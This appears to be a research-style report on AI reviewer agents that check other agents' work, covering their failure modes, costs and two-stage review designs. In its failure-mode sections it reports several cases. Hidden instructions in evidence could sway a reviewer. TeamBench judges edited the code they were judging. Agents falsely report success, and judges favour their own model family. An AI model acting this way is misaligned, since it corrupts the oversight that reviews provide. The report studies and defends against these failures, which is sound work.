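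OpenAI uses a version trained for code review on every proposed change to its own code. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a revision, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

These figures show that developers often act on the comments, but not that the revised code is better. A developer may follow bad advice or ignore a real problem. Trębacz and colleagues also report that accepted changes had fewer bug fixes later, but they give no figure and no comparison with unreviewed code.

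They deliberately let the reviewer miss some problems to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to make the comments with the highest expected value:

$$P(\text{correct})C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{wrong})C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, it is never worth making. For the checks that help train its coding models, OpenAI instead prioritizes catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms.

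In 2026, Anthropic described a system in which a separate evaluator uses a browser to click through an application while another agent builds it. Given a one-sentence request for a tool to make video games, a single agent built an application whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full system produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. It also had a planner that expanded the request into 16 features, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone.

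A later run with Claude Opus 4.6, which built a music editor for $124, shows more directly what the evaluator contributed. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on without capturing any sound. Anthropic also found that the newer model could do some tasks reliably without an evaluator. For those tasks, the evaluator added cost but little benefit, though it still helped with parts of an application at the limit of the model's ability.

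## How do reviewer agents go wrong?

A reviewer agent can make mistakes when deciding what to check, finding the evidence, reading it, judging when it has enough, and applying the criterion. Single-call graders also misread evidence and criteria, but they don't search or act, so they can't search the wrong folder or damage the work. Researchers have measured how often some of these faults occur, but the case for others, such as following instructions hidden in the evidence, rests mainly on argument.

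### Checking the wrong requirement

A reviewer that writes its own test of success may write one that rejects correct work. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates a verifier for each agent task and compares it with similar systems. On one Terminal-Bench task, two of the other systems guessed the exact answer, so their verifiers rejected the benchmark's reference solution. Veritas was often too strict as well. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and more information made the problem worse unless the system also had rules for writing verifiers. Official verifiers tended to accept incorrect work instead.

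A developer can expose an overly strict test by running it on work known to be correct. But for a new task with no reference solution, the only standard is the user's request. You et al. use the term "upstream lock-in" for the wider problem, in which a flawed rubric or a bad extraction of evidence at the start constrains every later judgment. A single-call grader given the same flawed rubric has the same problem.

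### Looking in the wrong place

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives an example in which an agent emails a slide deck to the group the user named. The trace looks like routine internal mail, and a judge that reads only the trace finds no harm. But the group includes an address outside the company. A reviewer can discover this only by looking up the group's members, which the agent never did.

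Agents often fail to use evidence of an error that is already in the trace. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' runs, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. In 44 runs, a verifier approved something it should have questioned. The checks it needed varied by run and included tracing the source of a claimed fact, inspecting the environment, and asking whether the task under review was the one the user had set.

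A reviewer with tools may approve work without using them to check it. In *TeamBench* (2026), one agent does the work and another judges it. An analysis of 384 cases in which the judge accepted faulty work found that some judges had not inspected the evidence. Others had repeated the working agent's claim of completion without checking it against the requirements. SAURON's rule that each proposed verdict must cite a verified finding makes both shortcuts harder.

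Software that shortens the evidence can also remove the part the reviewer needs. When Zhuge and colleagues tested ways to shorten GPT-Pilot's traces, their reviewer agreed with the human consensus on 86.6% of requirements if they cut the beginning and 82.5% if they cut the end. The end held most of the information about the finished project. A single-call grader would also lose that information if the end were cut.

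*Claw-Eval* (2026) reduces the risk by collecting each run's trace, a snapshot of its final state, and logs of the requests that outside services received. A reviewer can use the logs to check whether a request arrived instead of relying on the agent's claim.

### Misreading what a tool returns

SAURON once accepted a project milestone labeled "LLC filed" as support for a claim about a company filing, but the human annotators considered the claim unsupported. The reviewer had found a relevant record and read too much into it, because a milestone's label can describe either a planned step or a completed one.

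SAURON's faithfulness checker, which compares claims with their sources, catches many such errors. However, it receives at most 12,000 characters of a source, taken from the beginning and the end, so it may reject a true claim whose supporting passage is in the middle. It could also correctly confirm that a milestone is labeled "LLC filed" without establishing whether anyone filed the paperwork.

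On AJ-Bench's search tasks, Shi and colleagues have the reviewer work from summaries of long web pages, written by the same model. If a summary omits a date or a qualification, the reviewer may never know. They don't report how often this happens. A link back to the original text would let the reviewer check an important detail before relying on it.

Single-call graders have the same fault when they are given tool results. For example, Ghafouri's clinical judges sometimes passed a run after noting that a value contradicted the patient's record.

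### Stopping too early or not finishing

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies "partial satisfaction" as one of two main errors. The model finds evidence for part of a requirement and treats all of it as met. A reviewer agent can make this error by opening two of ten files and stopping. SAURON's coverage check for criteria with words like "all" is meant to prevent this.

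Some reviewers never reach a verdict. In TeamBench, judges accepted 49.4% of the faulty submissions they ruled on, but 942 verdicts were missing. Counting the missing verdicts as rejections lowers the rate to 22.3%. The two rates imply about 1,700 faulty submissions, of which the judges accepted 384, rejected roughly 390 and gave no verdict on more than half.

On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* found that a system called pi agreed best with the correct labels, scoring 0.67 on the items it judged. But pi gave no verdict on 67 of 189 items, and its score fell to 0.05 when missing verdicts counted as errors. Veritas left only seven items without a verdict. A reviewer agent can fail to give a verdict in more ways than a single-call grader, because a tool can crash or a budget can run out. Developers therefore need to report missing verdicts separately from wrong ones.

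### Carrying an early error forward

Zhuge et al. dropped the memory module from the 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge, suspecting that it made the reviewer too willing to pass a requirement after the previous one had passed. You et al. cite the module as a cautionary example because it had limited benefit and could propagate errors.

The evidence that memory makes reviewer agents less accurate is thin. Agreement with the human consensus was 90.2% before the researchers tried planning and memory, 88.5% with planning and 88.0% with memory. Adding memory lowered agreement by two of the 365 requirements if planning was still on, or by eight if it was off. The researchers did not test their explanation for the drop.

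Better evidence comes from agents that do tasks rather than review them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) compared several ways of storing past runs with versions that stored only correct ones. A driving agent performed worse whenever its memory could contain errors, because it imitated its past mistakes.

An early error can also spread without a memory module. In *AgentLens*, a benchmark for coding agents (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a judge that compares two runs relies mainly on earlier written reviews of each and consults the traces only to confirm details. If an earlier review overlooked a bug, the judge probably will too. Sharing checked observations instead of verdicts, as SAURON does, limits the damage, and so does returning to the source for anything that decides the outcome.

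### Reading a criterion too literally

Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 cases in which SAURON, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with the human labels on PA100.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter reading of a requirement | 34 | The report gave a billing date as "May 22" but left out the year |
| Stricter reading of a prohibition | 14 | The agent wrote to a dated memory file, which the annotators didn't count as a forbidden change |
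| More lenient reading | 6 | The report listed payments of $1,470 and $570 but not the required total of $2,040 |
| Misunderstanding, or a condition that never arose | 5 | The agent had to recheck data after a follow-up question that the user never asked |
| Confusion over how to record a prohibition | 3 | SAURON and the annotators agreed that there was no violation but recorded opposite verdicts |
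| Budget ran out | 2 | SAURON marked a met criterion as unmet |
| Missed violation | 1 | SAURON accepted the "LLC filed" milestone |

In 48 cases, SAURON applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed, and these appear to be the two cases with an exhausted budget and the one with a missed violation.

The usual error counts understate this strictness. A prohibition is marked "met" when the bad behavior occurred. So when SAURON wrongly accused an agent of breaking a prohibition, the scoring counted it as marking an unmet criterion as met, which is also how it counts an overlooked failure. These false accusations account for 14 of SAURON's 21 apparent oversights.

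Single-call graders can also read too literally. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports "requirement expansion" as the other main error, in which the model demands wording or reasoning that the rubric doesn't mention. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions, or conditions that had never arisen, as requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive and sometimes overlooked missing steps. Changing the model can therefore make grading stricter or more lenient, even with the same rubric.

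### Whose reading is correct?

Only the rubric can settle many of these disagreements. A billing date without a year is probably fine for a reader who knows which year it is, but the criterion specified May 22, 2026. Rubric writers can prevent such disputes by stating which details are essential and what to do if a condition never arises. They can also phrase prohibitions as "the agent did not change any other file", so that "met" always means the agent behaved well.

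Human labels depend on the same choices. PA100's two annotators initially disagreed with each other about twice as often as SAURON disagreed with the final labels. Sanayei and colleagues didn't sort Gandalf's 121 disagreements by cause, so it isn't clear how much of SAURON's lead comes from interpreting things the way the annotators did.

The three experts who labeled the 2024 DevAI runs described their own rules afterward. One passed code if it ran and met the requirement. Another judged the code by reading it, without running it, and was lenient when a requirement was vague. Their later debate could correct oversights, but it could also turn one defensible interpretation into the official answer.

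A review of disagreements also can't reveal cases where the reviewer and the annotators made the same mistake. Finding those would require rechecking a sample of the verdicts they agreed on.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A reviewer reads files, messages and web pages that other people or agents wrote, and some of that text may be meant to influence its verdict. You et al. list this as a danger for any judge with access to search engines, databases or live environments, and add that reviewers working together can pass unsafe instructions to one another. Sanayei et al. acknowledge that text written to sway SAURON could still mislead its model-based checks. Neither paper measures how often this happens. PAFault's prompt-injection tests check whether a reviewer notices that an agent obeyed a hidden instruction, but not whether the reviewer would resist one itself.

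A single-call grader sees the same text if it is in the packet, but the worst it can do is return a wrong verdict. A reviewer agent with broad permissions might also delete a file or send data elsewhere. Developers can reduce that risk by limiting what the reviewer's tools can do and requiring human approval for any action with outside effects.

Protecting the verdict is harder. An ordinary program doesn't follow instructions in the text, so where possible it can compare the stored value with the required one. SAURON's faithfulness checker is isolated, which protects it from misleading text elsewhere but not in the source it is checking.

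### Reviews that alter the work

Some TeamBench judges edited the code they were supposed to judge. A verdict on the edited code is weak evidence of whether the original was correct. Judges took over the other agent's role in this way 3.6 times as often when only prompt instructions separated the roles as when the system enforced the separation.

The simplest defense is to give the reviewer read-only access to the final state, which SAURON has. The verifier in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* also has read-only access and starts after the agent has finished.

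Some checks require an action, such as pressing a button to see whether it works. For these, the reviewer needs a copy of the environment that the developer can throw away, like the replayed environments in AJ-Bench. Replaying works only if the same actions always lead to the same result, so Shi and colleagues removed office tasks with unstable screens, such as those with pop-up windows.

Web pages are harder to copy. A price may be correct when the agent reads it and wrong an hour later, when the reviewer opens the same page. Shi and colleagues excluded or rewrote tasks that depended on fast-changing information, but they warn that connection problems can still affect their results on search tasks, and they don't estimate by how much. Saving each page when the agent visits it would let the reviewer judge what the agent saw, but the reviewer must still check the live page if the user needs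 the current price.

### Shared blind spots

A model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes. The review can still help. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna solved more tasks when another copy of Luna checked its claims, but that result doesn't show whether a different model would have caught more mistakes.

Podivilov and colleagues measured a related problem, judges favoring agents from their own model family. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, with one run by each model in every pair. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. Each favored its own family's agent in 18% of the comparisons and the other's in 5%. The imbalance was greatest on how pleasant the agent was to work with, where the judges favored their own family's agents in all 11 disagreements. On the quality of the final result, they did so in seven of ten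 disagreements. The judges compared recorded runs, so the bias can appear without tools.

There is less direct evidence on whether reviewers miss the same bugs as related models than on whether they favor a familiar style. Claude Opus 4.8 produced all the work in PA100. With Gandalf, the three Claude reviewers wrongly marked 75 to 112 criteria as met, compared with 43 to 76 for the three GPT-5.6 models. This gap could reflect leniency toward a related model, but it largely disappears with Archipelago, where the ranges were 74 to 102 for Claude and 60 to 112 for GPT-5.6. The models also differ in ability, and Sanayei and colleagues did not set out to test for favoritism.

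Using reviewers from different model families may help because they tend to make different mistakes. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A developer could have a person check the cases where the reviewers disagree. Without a figure for models from the same family, it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from mixing families. A majority vote can also fail when most models miss the same error. In Ghafouri's test, it caught fewer contradicted clinical values than the judges did on average.

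### Would a second review agree?

Podivilov and colleagues repeated their whole benchmark five times with the same agent, GLM-5.1. The overall score was stable, averaging 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.9, but results on individual tasks varied widely. Of the 32 combinations of task and simulated user, 15 passed the scripted checks every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

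Most of this variation probably came from the agent rather than the reviewer. The scripted checks, which involve no model judge, accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score. Researchers have to regrade the same saved run to isolate the reviewer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports close to perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.93) between a model judge's repeated classifications of agents' failures by type.

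A reviewer agent has an extra source of variation because it may inspect different things each time. On AJ-Bench, the reported spread in average F1 across three reviews of the same work grew with tools from 0.009 to 0.017 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.005 to 0.014 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Those spreads are small, and some models without tools varied more. Three reviews are too few to measure the difference well, and an average can stay steady while individual verdicts change in opposite directions.

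If reviewers save the evidence behind their verdicts, a person can compare the files and passages each one used when two reviews disagree, and see whether one reviewer missed something or both interpreted the same evidence differently.

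## When is a reviewer agent worth its cost?

A reviewer agent can cost less than a single-call grader, even though it makes many model calls to reach a verdict. Whether it is worth its cost depends on how often the work is faulty, how reliable the reviewer is, and how serious a missed fault or a false alarm would be.

### What a review costs

Sanayei and colleagues recorded costs on PAFault, their test with planted mistakes. Each review covers one criterion. The table shows averages per review with GPT-5.6 Sol and each reviewer's total input across all 1,274 reviews.

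| Reviewer | Cost | Time | Input tokens (millions) | Share of input from cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric (answer only) | $0.02 | 14 s | 3.8 | 78% |
| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | $0.07 | 53 s | 6.5 | 7% |
| SAURON | $0.21 | 30 s | 57.8 | 80% |
| Archipelago | $0.24 | 16 s | 33.3 | 16% |
| Autorubric with trace | $0.26 | 14 s | 36.3 | 13% |
| Gandalf | $0.67 | 140 s | 318.1 | 90% |
| Gandalf with trace | $0.99 | 66 s | 440.4 | 85% |

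SAURON cost ten times as much as the answer-only grader but slightly less than the same grader with the full trace. SAURON's total input was larger than the full-trace grader's because an agent resends its conversation at every turn. But 80% of SAURON's input was cached text, which model providers charge less for because they have recently processed and stored it. Excluding cached text, SAURON read about 12 million tokens and the full-trace grader about 32 million, because SAURON opened only the parts of each trace it needed. The full-trace grader was still twice as fast as SAURON.

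Caching can't offset the cost of reading far too much input. Gandalf with the trace took 85% of its input from the cache, but it still cost almost five times as much as SAURON because it read nearly eight times as much.

On PA100, an episode has 26 criteria on average, so a reviewer can save money by sharing evidence between them.

| Reviewer | Cost of the 100 episodes | Cost per episode | Cost per criterion |
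|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric (answer only) | $76 | $0.76 | $0.03 |
| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | $235 | $2.35 | $0.09 |
| SAURON | $298 | $2.98 | $0.12 |
| Gandalf | $388 | $3.88 | $0.15 |
| Archipelago | $2,058 | $20.58 | $0.80 |

SAURON cost little more than half as much per criterion as it did on PAFault. Archipelago, which judges every criterion separately, cost nearly seven times as much as SAURON, although it read only about a fifth more input. Archipelago's lower cache use may explain part of that gap. SAURON was also faster than Gandalf. Grading ten episodes one at a time took SAURON 17 minutes and Gandalf 71. With eight episodes running at once, the times were 3.6 and 7.8 minutes.

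The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of reviewer. With the small GPT-5.6 Luna, SAURON graded all of PA100 for $7.80 and made 131 errors. The answer-only grader with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about ten times as much and made 688 errors. Moving SAURON from Luna to the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra removed 35 errors at an extra cost of $1.62 per error, and moving from Terra to Sol removed another 31 at $7.52 per error. A developer who loses less than $7 from a wrong verdict would therefore do better with Terra than with Sol, though each figure comes from a single run.

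### Where the agent costs more

Selective reading saves little when the reviewer has to search for every kind of error. On TRAIL, SAURON with Sol cost $841, compared with $441 for Gandalf and $405 for the benchmark's single-call judge. A reviewer may need to examine the whole trace to rule out a category of error, and SAURON did this in several separate sessions. With Terra, a cheaper model, SAURON cost $202 and still scored better on every measure than Gandalf and the single-call judge did with Sol.

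Agents can also cost more without being much better. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests systems that check citations. Giving a model tools multiplied its estimated cost by 2.2 to 4.4, and the model caught more bad citations but also raised more false alarms. The rule-based program bibtex-updater achieved a similar balance of catches and false alarms without any model calls, for a fraction of a cent per citation. Where a developer can write such a program, as with the scripts that beat a model judge in *OpenComputer*, it makes sense to run it first and keep the agent for requirements the program can't check.

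Code review is one of the more expensive uses of reviewer agents. According to Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code*, several agents examine each proposed change in parallel, another step checks their findings, and the review takes 20 minutes on average. *Code Review for Claude Code*, daily.dev's summary of the launch announcement, gives an average price of $15 to $25. Suppose a review costs $20, one change in ten has a serious bug, and the reviewer catches 80% of these bugs. The review then pays for itself only if a missed bug costs more than $250, even before counting false alarms.

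### How many flags are right?

A reviewer's flags become less trustworthy as faults become rarer. If $p$ is the share of items that are faulty, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

The next table applies the PAFault rates to 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty.

| Reviewer | Faults flagged | Correct items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
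|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON (97% detection, 2% false alarms) | 97 | 18 | 84% |
| Autorubric with trace (84%, 13%) | 84 | 117 | 42% |
| Autorubric, answer only (51%, 68%) | 51 | 612 | 8% |

The grader that sees the trace catches most of the faults, but more than half of its flags are wrong. The grader that sees only the answer does worse than chance, since 8% of the items it flags are faulty, compared with 10% of all items.

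If only 1% of items are faulty, the share of correct flags falls to 33% for SAURON, 6% for the trace-fed grader and under 1% for the answer-only grader. Small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate also affect this share. If SAURON's true rate were 4% instead of 2%, its share of correct flags in the table would fall from 84% to 73%.

Some of the answer-only grader's false alarms are probably abstentions, which a developer could treat as requests for more evidence instead.

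### The expected cost of an item

To compare reviewers, a developer can add the price of the review to the expected cost of its mistakes:

$$c + p(1-d)M + (1-p)fA$$

Here $c$ is the cost of the review, $M$ is the cost of missing a fault, and $A$ is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time someone spends rechecking good work. The formula leaves out the cost of repairing the faults the reviewer finds.

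Suppose 10% of items are faulty, a miss costs $50 and a false alarm costs $5. For SAURON, the expected cost is

$$0.21 + 0.1 \times 0.03 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 5 = \$0.45.$$

The expected cost is $1.65 with the trace-fed grader, $5.53 with the answer-only grader, and $5.00 with no review. The answer-only grader is the cheapest reviewer to run, but it is worse than no review. It is also worse than flagging every item without looking, which would cost $4.50 by the same formula.

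The next table varies the fault rate and the cost of a miss, and keeps the cost of a false alarm at $5.

| Fault rate | Cost of a miss | No review | Answer only | With trace | SAURON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $5.00 | $5.53 | $1.65 | $0.45 |
| 10% | $500 | $50.00 | $27.58 | $8.85 | $1.80 |
| 50% | $50 | $25.00 | $13.97 | $4.59 | $1.01 |
| 1% | $50 | $0.50 | $3.63 | $0.98 | $0.32 |
| 1% | $10 | $0.10 | $3.44 | $0.92 | $0.31 |

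When faults are rare and cheap, it is best to skip review. At a fault rate of 10%, SAURON is worth its cost once a missed fault costs more than about $3, and the answer-only grader once it costs more than $60. If a missed fault costs $50, SAURON is worth using when more than about 0.6% of items are faulty, and the trace-fed grader when more than about 2% are.

SAURON beats the trace-fed grader in every row because on PAFault it was cheaper, caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms. Changing $p$, $M$ or $A$ cannot reverse that order, but it could be different on other work, since these rates come from one test set of planted faults. The two were about equally accurate on faults visible in the trace, so for those faults the choice depends on price and speed.

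On Dücker and colleagues' investment-banking tasks, Gandalf's error rate was only 1.9 percentage points below the trace-fed grader's. That difference is worth up to $0.95 per criterion if each wrong verdict costs $50, but less than $0.04 if each costs $2.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to an agent

A developer can also have a cheap grader judge everything and send only uncertain cases to a more expensive reviewer. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes an early version, which starts with a weak judge and moves to a stronger one if the first judge's confidence is too low. Most of the 2026 measurements pair two models that read the same text, so they show how well confidence works as a filter but don't test an agent as the second stage.

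Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used Jev as a first-stage judge. Jev is an inexpensive commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. When its confidence was below 90%, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev passed 31% of the cases to GPT-6 Astra, and these contained 85% of Jev's errors. The combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. On harder material, with stricter thresholds, Jev passed on 74% of the cases. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but cost only about a quarter less.

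A two-stage system needs a good first stage. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a system with Jev as the first stage came within a point of the stronger judge's accuracy on one benchmark while sending that judge 10% of the cases, at 15% of the cost. With a weaker first stage, the system had to send 80% of the cases to get equally close.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to testing a grader backed by an agent. Its judge first checks a factual answer from memory. If it is unsure, the system searches the web and the judge tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. With a target error rate of at most 20% among its verdicts, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the questions in one trivia set without searching, while the smaller Qwen3-4B settled only 9%. On a harder set, searching let Qwen3-8B give a verdict on 82% of questions instead of 7%. However,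 searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases. The search was also a single fixed query, so the judge could not follow up on what it found.

### Mistakes that never reach the agent

If the first stage confidently passes a faulty item, the agent never checks it. If the first stage sends on a share $s$ of faulty items and the agent detects a share $d_2$ of those, the whole system detects only $s \times d_2$ of all faulty items, which is at most $s$ even with a perfect agent.

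Suppose a developer has SAURON review only the items that the answer-only grader flags. At its PAFault rates, the grader flags 66% of all items but only 51% of the faulty ones. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the system catches 49% of the faults. The average price of a review falls from $0.21 to $0.16, but the expected cost, using the earlier values, rises from $0.45 to $2.75 because the system misses more faults.

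Skipping the agent makes sense when an item's chance of being faulty is below the break-even rate. With those same values, that rate is 0.6% for SAURON, so the grader would need at least 99.4% confidence that an item is correct before the agent could be skipped. Jev's confidence wasn't that reliable. Among verdicts it gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.8% were wrong on ordinary pairs and 5.7% on a harder set. For a $20 code review that catches 80% of bugs, when each missed bug costs $500, the break-even rate is 5%, so the grader would need only 95% confidence. Two-stage review is therefore more useful when the agent is expensive.

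A grader's confidence is least useful when the material is misleading. On pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborately written, 7.9% of Jev's confident verdicts were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. An agent's polished but false report of success could have the same effect on a first-stage grader. If an agent reports that the sales workbook is done but never saved the file, the grader may pass the work with high confidence, and then nobody would try to open the file.

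A second grader may not help even when the case reaches it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave three other inexpensive models the items on which Jev had made its most confident errors across seven sets of graded text. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Using them as a second stage saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. An agent that opens the saved file has a better chance of correcting the error because it has evidence the first grader lacked.

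A system could route each criterion by the evidence it needs instead of by the grader's confidence. A grader could decide whether a message mentions a deadline, while an agent would check every criterion about a saved file. SAURON's instructions already divide criteria in a similar way within a single review.

### Measuring what the first stage misses

The two-stage system's mistakes may not show in its records, because an item the first stage wrongly passes looks the same there as a correct one. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this in systems where a small model answers mathematics questions and a second model decides which answers to replace. By the second model's verdicts, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32% as the researchers retrained the small model.

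On harder questions, a cheap checker accepted 42% of the wrong answers. Stronger checkers accepted 5% to 9%, but one of them rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which used up much of the saving. Mistakes by better models were also harder to catch. One checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger. A first-stage checker that works well today may therefore miss more mistakes when the developer upgrades the agent it checks.

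Li and colleagues recommend setting the confidence threshold on about 100 labeled items from the actual work and leaving a margin because the sample is small. In their simulations, the margin cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. A developer can then keep checking by sending the agent a random sample of the items that the first stage passes. At SAURON's price on PAFault, reviewing one in twenty of these items would add about a cent per item.
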